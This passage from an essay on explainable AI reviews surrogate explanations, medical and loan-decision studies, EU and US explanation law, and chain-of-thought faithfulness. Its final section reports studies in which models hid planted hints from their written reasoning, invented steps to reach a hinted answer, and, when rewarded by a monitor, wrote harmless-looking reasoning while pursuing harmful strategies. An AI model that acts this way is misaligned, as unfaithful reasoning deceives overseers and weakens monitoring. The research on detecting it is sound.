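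The loan example shows that passing both tests would not be enough. The surrogate −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b passes the first because it reproduces all four of the bank's decisions. It passes the second because it gives weight to both features, so there is nothing to remove. It still misrepresents the bank's rule. The tests can show that an explanation names the right features, but not that it describes how they work together.

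Explanations need stricter tests for some readers than for others. Sullivan allows that a probably correct explanation may be good enough for a developer looking for bugs, who can investigate further. An applicant usually wants the actual reason she was refused. Fleisher agrees that truth matters here. If a bank owes her a reason and says that her income was too low when it refused her for another reason, it has failed her, however clear the explanation. His defence of simplified explanations therefore applies only when they give the right reason.

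Fleisher also says that scientists understand the limits of the gas law well, and Sullivan adds that the law succeeds mainly because its audience knows enough physics to see where it idealises. Many people who receive explanations of AI systems, by contrast, know little about machine learning. Páez accepts surrogates only if they are as faithful as possible, their limitations are fully disclosed, and users know where they break down, but the bank's customer is not told about these limitations.

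In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez becomes more doubtful about methods that explain one decision at a time, which he calls "a very imperfect tool". He prefers very simple surrogates for the whole model, such as a short decision tree, because people need some idea of how a model works in general to understand an explanation of one decision. But the additive surrogate for the loan model covered every case and was still misleading, so explaining the whole model is not enough.

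Fleisher concedes that explanation methods may not produce well-supported models in many of their current uses, and claims only that nothing in principle prevents them from doing so. That seems right. But the comparison with science also sets a standard for explanations. Physicists trust the gas law because of its record of successful predictions, and explanations of AI systems would need a similar record of helping people make better decisions.

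### The dispute in medicine

Critics and defenders of explanations have argued most directly about this in medicine. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), say that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", making them think they understand the black box better than they do. Doctors may interpret an explanation to fit what they already believe, or become overconfident because it looks so simple. A rough approximation of the system's reasoning may also mislead people investigating its mistakes.

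They mainly argue against a rule requiring medical AI systems to provide explanations. Such a rule could keep out accurate models that are hard to approximate, for instance in image recognition or genetics. They would rather have regulators assess how well a system performs when its intended users work with it, and require clinical trials at least for the riskier systems. Most medical AI devices in the United States had reached the market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

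Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, take a similar position, warning that explanations can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Páez reports their example of a heat map laid over a chest X-ray to show which areas a network used to diagnose pneumonia. Even the brightest area contains both useful and useless information, and the map doesn't show which information influenced the diagnosis. A doctor has to infer this, and may settle on whatever she already suspected. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models rigorously on data from inside and outside the hospital, and oppose requiring explanations.

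These are good reasons not to treat an explanation as proof that a system is safe, but they don't show that doctors do better without one. Tests of the system on its own can't show this either, because they leave out the doctor. The clinical trials that Babic and colleagues want could settle the question if only some of the doctors received explanations.

Babic and colleagues also propose letting users change the inputs and see how the system's output changes. A neonatologist and prospective parents might do this with a decision aid when discussing whether to resuscitate a very premature baby. This is close to giving them counterfactual explanations, except that they choose which inputs to change and the results come directly from the model. The proposal suggests that the critics object more to approximating a black box than to explaining it from outside.

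Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on the grounds that they help doctors understand what a system does, make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. The first claim concerns *functional understanding*, which is roughly a grasp of how outputs depend on inputs without knowledge of the mechanism. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how changing a model's input would change its output. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a doctor who can do this is better placed to decide how much weight to give the system's advice.

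Hatherley and colleagues cite Páez in support, but he thinks functional understanding falls short of what explainable AI is supposed to provide. He compares trusting a model on this basis to trusting a reliable oracle. His main worry is that a pattern that held in past data may not hold in future. A doctor using the network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images might learn to predict its answers quite well at her own hospital without finding out about the word. She would then be unprepared if the system moved to a hospital that labelled its images differently. Functional understanding can still be useful in familiar cases, so Hatherley and colleagues' claim holds in a weaker form than Páez would want.

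The claim about justification is the weakest. Hatherley and colleagues accept that an explanation can't show that the system's answer is correct. They suggest combining the explanation with information about how the company designed the system, what data it used, how reliable the system is and where it tends to fail. That information could justify relying on the system, but it might do so equally well without the explanation.

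They also point out that a good justification for a decision need not be the actual reason for it. A manager may reject an upgrade by citing the budget when he is really worried about his own job, and the lack of money is still a good reason. But they admit that such a justification is unreliable for predicting what he will do, because he would still say no if the money became available. A doctor has the same problem when an explanation gives a medically sensible reason that the model did not use. She can't use it to predict what the model will do with the next patient, for whom that reason no longer holds.

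### What counts as better decisions

Experiments can test the claim about accuracy more directly than the others, but they need a clear measure of success. A doctor who feels better informed may not make better decisions, so the measure should be whether she accepts the system's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, similarly propose defining understanding by people's abilities, and telling good advice from bad is the ability a doctor most needs here.

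Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a system judges whether each of 100 scans shows a lesion and gets 90 right. A doctor who sees no explanations accepts 80 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers. The table compares her results with those she might get with two kinds of explanation.

| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers rejected (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
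|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Explanation that helps her tell good advice from bad | 81 | 5 | 86 |

The merely convincing explanation raises her accuracy by eight percentage points, even though she catches one of the system's mistakes instead of two. Her accuracy rises only because the system is usually right. If the system became unreliable, for instance with a new type of scanner, the same explanation would lead her to accept more mistakes. Readers of a study that reports only overall accuracy can't distinguish this gain from real help.

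Even in the last row, she makes fewer correct decisions than the 90 she would have made by accepting every answer. To beat the system, she has to overrule more of its wrong answers than its right ones. This is difficult when only 10 of its 100 answers are wrong, so a hospital should compare the doctor using the system with both the system alone and the doctor alone.

### Experiments on advice

Hatherley and colleagues' best evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box alone. The radiologists with maps were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This pattern matches the last row of the table, so the maps did more than make the advice convincing. Critics of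 saliency maps would not have expected such a result, because the maps often fail tests of whether they match the network.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that one study of one task can't establish that saliency maps generally help doctors. They also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations sometimes reduced people's overreliance on AI systems. But Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not reduce people's tendency to defer to a system without checking, and sometimes increased it. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that explanations sometimes made people and AI systems perform worse together than they did without explanations.

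Other studies measured trust. In one, explanations didn't increase people's trust in black boxes. That isn't a failure, because more trust would be harmful if the system were bad. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that explanations containing no information produced about as much trust as real ones, which is a good reason to stop using reported trust as evidence that an explanation helps.

An explanation can fail to help because it is wrong, or because people stop thinking once they have it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues both found that people can do worse even with an accurate view of a readable model.

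Hatherley and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the second problem. Doctors could record their own judgment before seeing the system's, or wait 30 seconds for its advice. The system could also show several possible answers instead of one, so that doctors have to choose. These precautions are sensible, but a doctor who makes her own diagnosis first might catch more mistakes whether or not an explanation follows. Researchers would have to test the delay and the explanation separately to find out which one helped.

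### An experiment on a refused loan

A loan applicant is in a different position from a doctor because she can't reject the bank's decision. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her work out what to do next. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) tested this with 400 adults in France, randomly divided into four groups of 100. They imagined that an algorithm had used six facts about them and their application to refuse them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months.

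The first group got no explanation. The second saw a points table that showed how a simple model had reached the decision. For the other two groups, a small neural network made the decision. One saw how much each fact had counted, according to Shapley values, and the other saw what loan amount or duration would have changed the decision. The two models were about equally accurate on the data, and John-Mathews chose a case for which the post-hoc explanation was the same for both models.

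Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the algorithm, whether they knew how to change their request to get the loan, and whether they could predict the algorithm's answer to a different request. They then answered two factual questions about each. Each cell of the table gives the average rating, then the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Explanation | Understanding the decision | Changing the request | Predicting other requests |
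|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 / 1.06 | 3.97 / 0.49 | 3.93 / 0.78 |
| Points table | 4.90 / 1.36 | 4.84 / 1.36 | 5.02 / 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.45 / 1.52 | 4.46 / 0.55 | 4.31 / 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 3.98 / 1.16 | 4.86 / 1.05 | 4.36 / 0.56 |

People shown Shapley values gave the best answers about whether a fact had counted for or against the applicant. They also became more confident that they knew how to change their request, but they did hardly better on questions about this than people given no explanation. Knowing that the size of a loan mattered didn't tell them whether to ask for more or less. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about such attributions would lead us to expect this.

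Counterfactuals were much better for this purpose and more than doubled the number of correct answers, partly because the questions were about the loan's amount and duration, which were exactly what the counterfactuals covered. But when asked about facts the counterfactuals had left out, people who saw them did worse than the group with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from the rest of the model.

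Common sense would not have helped much with some of the questions. Few people would guess that the correct way to improve the application was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500. This makes the test a good measure of what people learned from the explanations. But it involved one imaginary loan and only two questions on each topic, and people with real money at stake might study an explanation more carefully.

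Even Shapley values that described the network accurately could have produced these results. The values showed applicants which facts had counted, and applicants wrongly assumed this was enough to plan their next application. The points table was the only explanation that clearly improved all three test scores, and the bank could have used it to make the decision with about the same accuracy.

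## Explanations supplied by interested parties, and what the law requires

The researcher who wrote the explanations in the French loan experiment had nothing to gain by misleading the participants, but a real bank might. The bank wants to avoid complaints and lawsuits, and it decides which explanation to give a refused customer, who may be looking for grounds to complain.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues call this an *adversarial* context. In a *cooperative* context, such as debugging or scientific research, everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. The same is largely true when a company builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. Bordt and colleagues think post-hoc explanations of single decisions have many uses in cooperative contexts but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial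 ones.

### One decision, many defensible explanations

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A bank would rather give explanations that customers can't use against it.
2. A decision by a complicated model has many possible explanations, all from respectable methods, and nothing about the model makes one of them the correct one.
3. The bank can therefore choose a convenient explanation without doing anything an examiner could call improper.
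4. An explanation chosen in this way can't be relied on to help the customer contest the decision or do better next time.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Even a single method can offer many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features.

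The bank also chooses the model, which affects the explanations. On the German data, boosted decision trees were right 76 per cent of the time and logistic regression 74 per cent. Bordt and colleagues found that, for a typical person on whom the two models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. Because the models are about equally accurate, an examiner would find it hard to argue that a company should have picked the other one.

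Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who would have got it with £4,000 more income, one fewer missed payment, or a different postcode. If the bank tells her only about the income, she may look for a better-paid job and never ask about postcodes, which can stand in for race. The bank's explanation is true, and anyone who reran the model would confirm it. Researchers have also deliberately built discriminatory models whose explanations looked innocuous.

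Bordt and colleagues go too far when they say that a complicated model has no true reason for its decision. Whether a different postcode would have reversed the refusal has a definite answer. But several such answers are true at once, and the bank can choose which to give. A regulator could narrow that choice without finding the one correct explanation, much as accounting standards restrict how companies value their inventory even though several methods are defensible. It could fix the baseline for attributions, or require banks to report every single change below a certain size that would have reversed the decision, though the bank would still choose the model.

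The first premise also holds more firmly for some reasons behind a decision than for others. Bordt and colleagues point out that people who expect to keep dealing with each other have an incentive to give correct explanations, because a wrong one would make others trust them less later. A bank that wants an applicant back in a year may truthfully tell her to pay off a credit card, but it has much less incentive to tell her about the postcode.

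### Explanation in place of disclosure

*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) argues that the problem goes beyond which explanation is chosen, because the language of explanation has changed what transparency means. The word has usually meant that outsiders can see public records and judge for themselves, but in AI it has come to mean an account that passes through the system's provider and that outsiders cannot check. The paper also criticises the secrecy rules in the European Union's AI Act and concludes that disclosure is necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

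They were writing about a draft of the Act. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026, so their thesis can be tested against the current law.

Article 13 supports them. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions. The article gives the bank's customer no entitlement. Bordt and colleagues examined a draft with very similar wording and doubted that it created any duty to explain in the computer science sense.

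The Act does let some public bodies check the provider's account. Under Article 74, national authorities can see a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation. The Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament adopted amendments that added Article 75a, which gives more powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI. The Office can now inspect companies' premises, question their staff, appoint independent auditors, and order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. A company that gives it incorrect or misleading information can be fined.

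These powers have gaps. The AI Office's powers mostly cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that belong to very large online platforms and search engines. They exclude systems from financial institutions that already have their own supervisors, so national authorities would normally oversee a bank's loan model. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed only a few countries that had told the Commission which authority to contact. Article 78 also requires authorities to protect trade secrets, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies' secrecy claims will make enforcement harder.

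Busuioc and colleagues are therefore right about customers and the general public, who get little more than an interested party's account, but wrong about regulators, at least as the law is written.

### What a refused phone customer was owed

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives individuals more than Article 13 of the AI Act does. The GDPR's Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals during this dispute.

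The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled what the law requires on 27 February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract because she failed an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the contract would have cost €10 a month and CK's credit score was good, so the information she had been given didn't seem to fit the decision.

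A credit agency might reply that it only calculates scores and leaves the decisions to its clients. The Court had already rejected this defence in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score counts as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

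In CK's case the Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, and handing over an algorithm would not be enough. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

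The GDPR thus requires explanations to be both intelligible and faithful. The word "actually" rules out a plausible story unrelated to how the agency reached the score. The surrogate formula for the bank's loan model should fail this standard, because the bank never added up separate credits for income and record. The Court was less clear about what kind of fidelity it required. "Procedure and principles" suggests that an explanation must match the model's computation, whereas a statement about how different data would have changed the result only has to match the model's outputs. The Court also gave no rule for choosing among a hundred such statements, so Bordt and colleagues' objection still applies.

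The case was about a company that kept its method secret. It leaves open what a company owes its customers when even its own engineers can't state the principles its neural network applied. On a strict reading, such a company could not lawfully use the network for these decisions, but a court might well accept a true counterfactual in place of those principles.

### Trade secrets and the check on accuracy

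Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law normally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country can't make this the general rule. If a company believes an explanation would give away a secret, it has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, treat this procedure as a model for the AI Act.

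This arrangement partly addresses the worry about interested parties, because someone outside the company now sees the evidence. It also weakens one objection to disclosure that supporters of post-hoc explanations have relied on, since a company can reveal its method to a judge without revealing it to competitors.

However, the authority's task is to decide what the customer may see, not to test whether the explanation is right. The *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), which advised the Court before it ruled in CK's case, did address how to verify that the information she received was accurate and consistent with her rating. An authority that has both the explanation and the method can compare them if its staff know how. They could check an explanation against a points table with a calculator, but for a large model they would have to rerun the model.

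The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. The European Parliament was still considering them in August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that the GDPR does not clearly give them. When an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a bank can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal. Article 86 doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

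The article explicitly requires explanations to be intelligible, but it requires them to be faithful only by implication, since a false explanation would hardly be meaningful. A bank could still describe the system's role accurately ("the score was the main reason for our refusal") and list the main elements of the decision without explaining how the model arrived at the score. Such an explanation is closer to a statement of reasons than to an account of the model.

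As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, the duty to explain a decision falls on the deployer, who depends on the provider's instructions for the necessary information. If a bank buys its model from a software company, the customer's explanation therefore depends on two interested parties. The software company has a reason to make its model look sensible to the bank, which has its own reason to make the decision look sensible to the customer.

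The date the right takes effect is hard to establish, but it seems to be 2 August 2026, when the Act was due to apply generally. The 2026 amendments postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its start date seems not to have moved.

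The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act may be of little use before December 2027. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III and don't apply until then, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. A customer could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. Even if she won, the provider's duty to supply instructions under Article 13 is also postponed, so the bank might have to explain a model before the provider had to give the bank instructions for it.

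### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before neural networks became a concern. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons, which lenders give in an adverse-action notice. Telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

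Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must say so in the notice, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

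For scoring systems, even the real reason depends on a baseline. The commentary permits several ways to pick the principal reasons and describes two. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose a lender uses a points table with two factors, and the applicant scores 40 in total when she needed 55:

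| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Credit record | 30 | 38 | 8 | 42 | 12 |

Her main problem is her income by the first method and her credit record by the second. With only two factors, the notice could mention both. A model with 50 factors would leave more room for choice because, according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Bordt and colleagues worry about this choice, which arises here even though anyone could read the model. Interpretable models are therefore not a complete remedy. Bordt and colleagues expect them to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on how they fare when the parties have opposing interests.

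The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied the rule to AI in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to understand. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that use them must be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In the second, from 2023, it told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason wasn't listed.

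The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the circular on complex algorithms among them. The notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute what the documents said, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, which still require the real reasons.

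Lenders no longer have the CFPB's clearest statement that an unvalidated approximation isn't good enough. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025), the CFPB was also cutting back enforcement. A lender that sends out unchecked SHAP values as reasons may still be breaking the law, but the CFPB is less likely to act against it.

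### Letting auditors test the model

Neither the European nor the American rules give a customer any means of testing the explanation she is given. One response is to let somebody else test it. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, discusses this as *qualified transparency*, in which oversight bodies get access to a system while its details stay confidential. Like Rudin's policy proposals, it makes the company answer to somebody who can look beyond the explanation.

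Bordt and colleagues also favour outside examination, but they think it makes explanations redundant. An examiner has to run the model to check an explanation, and if she can run it, she can test it for discrimination directly.

This argument is convincing about discrimination, but less so about the explanations themselves. The bank will keep sending them to customers, who may change jobs or drop a complaint because of what they read, and an auditor who ignored the explanations would leave these customers unprotected.

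Auditing the letters looks feasible, at least for counterfactuals. An auditor could take 1,000 refusals by a model with 20 features and try five other values for each feature, changing one feature at a time. That takes 100 runs per refusal, or 100,000 in all, which is little work for a computer. She could then check whether what the bank told each customer was true, and see what it left out. If a different postcode would have reversed 200 of the refusals and none of the 1,000 letters mentions postcodes, the bank should explain the omission.

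The test would miss changes that work only in combination, and it would be hard to apply to attributions because the auditor would first need to know the baseline. The auditor would also need the version of the model that made the decisions, which the bank may have replaced within weeks. Article 75a provides for this problem by letting the AI Office order companies to keep data and documents.

Auditors can also have conflicts of interest, because one whom the bank hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. Under Article 75a the AI Office appoints the auditors, and it can recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. Bordt and colleagues warn that even an examiner with the source code and all the training data would struggle to show that a company's choices were improper, and that checking a large development team's work might take more people and money than any examiner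 has.

An individual's most practical route may be to complain to the authorities under Article 85 of the AI Act. The AI Office can use its powers in response to a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. A customer who suspects that her letter left something out could complain without first proving it. But a complaint about a bank's letter would normally go to a national authority, and the outcome would depend on whether that authority had the staff to rerun the model.

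## Language models as explainers, and explanations of language models

A bank could also have a language model decide loan applications and write the letters explaining its decisions. A refused applicant would get a few fluent paragraphs with no baseline to ask about. Rudin objects that an explanation is a second model that can disagree with the first. Here the same model would produce both the decision and the explanation, but it could still give a false account of its decision.

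### Reasoning in writing

A *chain of thought* is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. To find its perimeter, a model typically writes out Pythagoras's theorem, calculates that the third side is 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Users can ask for such steps, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write them without being asked.

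Writing out the steps in a chain of thought often improves a language model's answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and whatever it has already written is part of the input for the next token. A chain of thought can therefore help cause the answer, unlike a LIME chart. Afroogh and colleagues call any account that a language model gives of its own output a *self-explanation*. A self-explanation written after the answer can't have helped cause it either.

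A chain of thought is *plausible* if it looks to a reader like a good way to reach the answer, and *faithful* if it matches how the model reached it. The steps for the triangle are plausible, but a model that had seen many triangles with sides of 5, 12 and 13 might have recalled the answer without using those steps. Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include everything important that influenced the answer. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they estimate that 244 treated the chains as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous vehicles (17 of 27).

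### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test a chain of thought by planting a cause and checking whether the text mentions it, even though they have no record of the model's actual reasoning to compare it with. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

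In 2025 Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test on newer reasoning models. They put an answer into the prompt as a hint, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. The models usually chose the suggested answer, often when they would otherwise have given a different one. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In one case the hint gave 4 as the answer to a trigonometry problem, and the model's written calculation included an invented step that led to 4.

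These rates depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. But *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that they tested only hints that tempt a model to agree with somebody's opinion. Training a model to reason seems to make its text more informative, but no single figure describes how faithful a model is. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also found systematic underreporting across over 9,000 test cases with hints.

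Chains of thought can be unfaithful without any planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary benchmark questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Barez and colleagues also describe models silently correcting their errors. One model gave a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later used the correct value, 13. Following its written steps would have led to a different answer from the one it gave.

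### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests with hints confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network does many things in parallel, and a readable paragraph has to leave most of them out. On multi-step reasoning questions, many of the chains that failed the hint test, and more than half for some models, were faithful by other measures. The models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation for answering.

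A rate of 25 per cent does not imply that the other 75 per cent of chains are false throughout, because a chain that omits a hint may still describe its other steps correctly. But if the hint changed the answer, the chain leaves out one of the few things a reader needed to know, as a bank's letter does when it omits a decisive postcode.

The other measures have problems too. In one, researchers delete a step and see whether the answer changes. When they deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. The step may have done nothing, or the model may have switched to another way of reaching the answer when the step was removed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

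### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The architecture of language models gives a better reason to read their chains of thought than plausibility does. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before producing the next token. At each layer, it can use what it computed for earlier tokens, but only the results from earlier layers. A result from a late layer can't return to the first layer unless the model writes it down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that writing is a model's only way to deliberate for longer than its layers allow.

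On a hard enough problem, a model has to do some of its reasoning in the text it writes, so someone reading that text has a fair chance of spotting a plan to cheat. When a multiple-choice prompt includes the answer as a hint, the model can choose it without writing any reasoning, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence of how it behaves on harder tasks.

This argument has limits. When researchers gave some models meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots, the models solved problems they had previously failed. This shows that a model can benefit from extra text whatever the text says. It doesn't refute the argument, because dots provide room for more parallel computation but not for more consecutive steps. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable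 to a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

Researchers distinguish fidelity from *monitorability*, which is roughly how well a reader could detect what matters from the text. *Lie to Me* describes evidence that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors, and that monitorability varies sharply between model families. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, so it may not improve with each new model.

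Which text people can read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) concerns differences between open-weight models' written reasoning and their answers. A bank's customer would see only the letter, not the model's reasoning.

Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communication, and that a chain whose steps demonstrably affect the answer offers partial transparency. They object to treating a chain of thought as sufficient without further checks. The evidence supports this position, which is milder than their title.

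### Replacing part of the network

Researchers can also check a self-explanation by looking inside the model. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. But they found two calculations running in parallel in the network. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95.

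They found this with an *attribution graph*, a method set out by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. Neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. They keep the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. The transcoder's units are called features, and training minimises

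Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features),

where y is the output of one of the original layers, ŷ is the transcoder's imitation of it, and the sum covers all the layers. A larger λ means fewer active features and a worse imitation. For a small model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. With so few active at once, people can often tell what a feature responds to, such as the word "digital" or a sum ending in 5.

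Replacing the original parts with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match on ordinary text may well be better.

Researchers make the imitation match the original model exactly on a particular prompt by adding the difference between each original layer's output and the imitation's, and by holding attention fixed at the values it had on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the result behaves identically to the original model only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

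The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model. Its nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has the weight a × w, where a is how active the first feature is and w is the strength of its connection to the second.

Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph can't show what produced them. Researchers use two scores to measure how much is missing. *Completeness* is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. *Replacement* is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt rather than to an error node. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which tests another transcoder design,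 reports 0.902 and 0.617 for its best version. Even in that version, more than a third of the influence on the output starts from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

The scores don't account for what the method omits by design. The method holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the N was already in the prompt, and the graph showed little influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word mattered mainly by directing attention.

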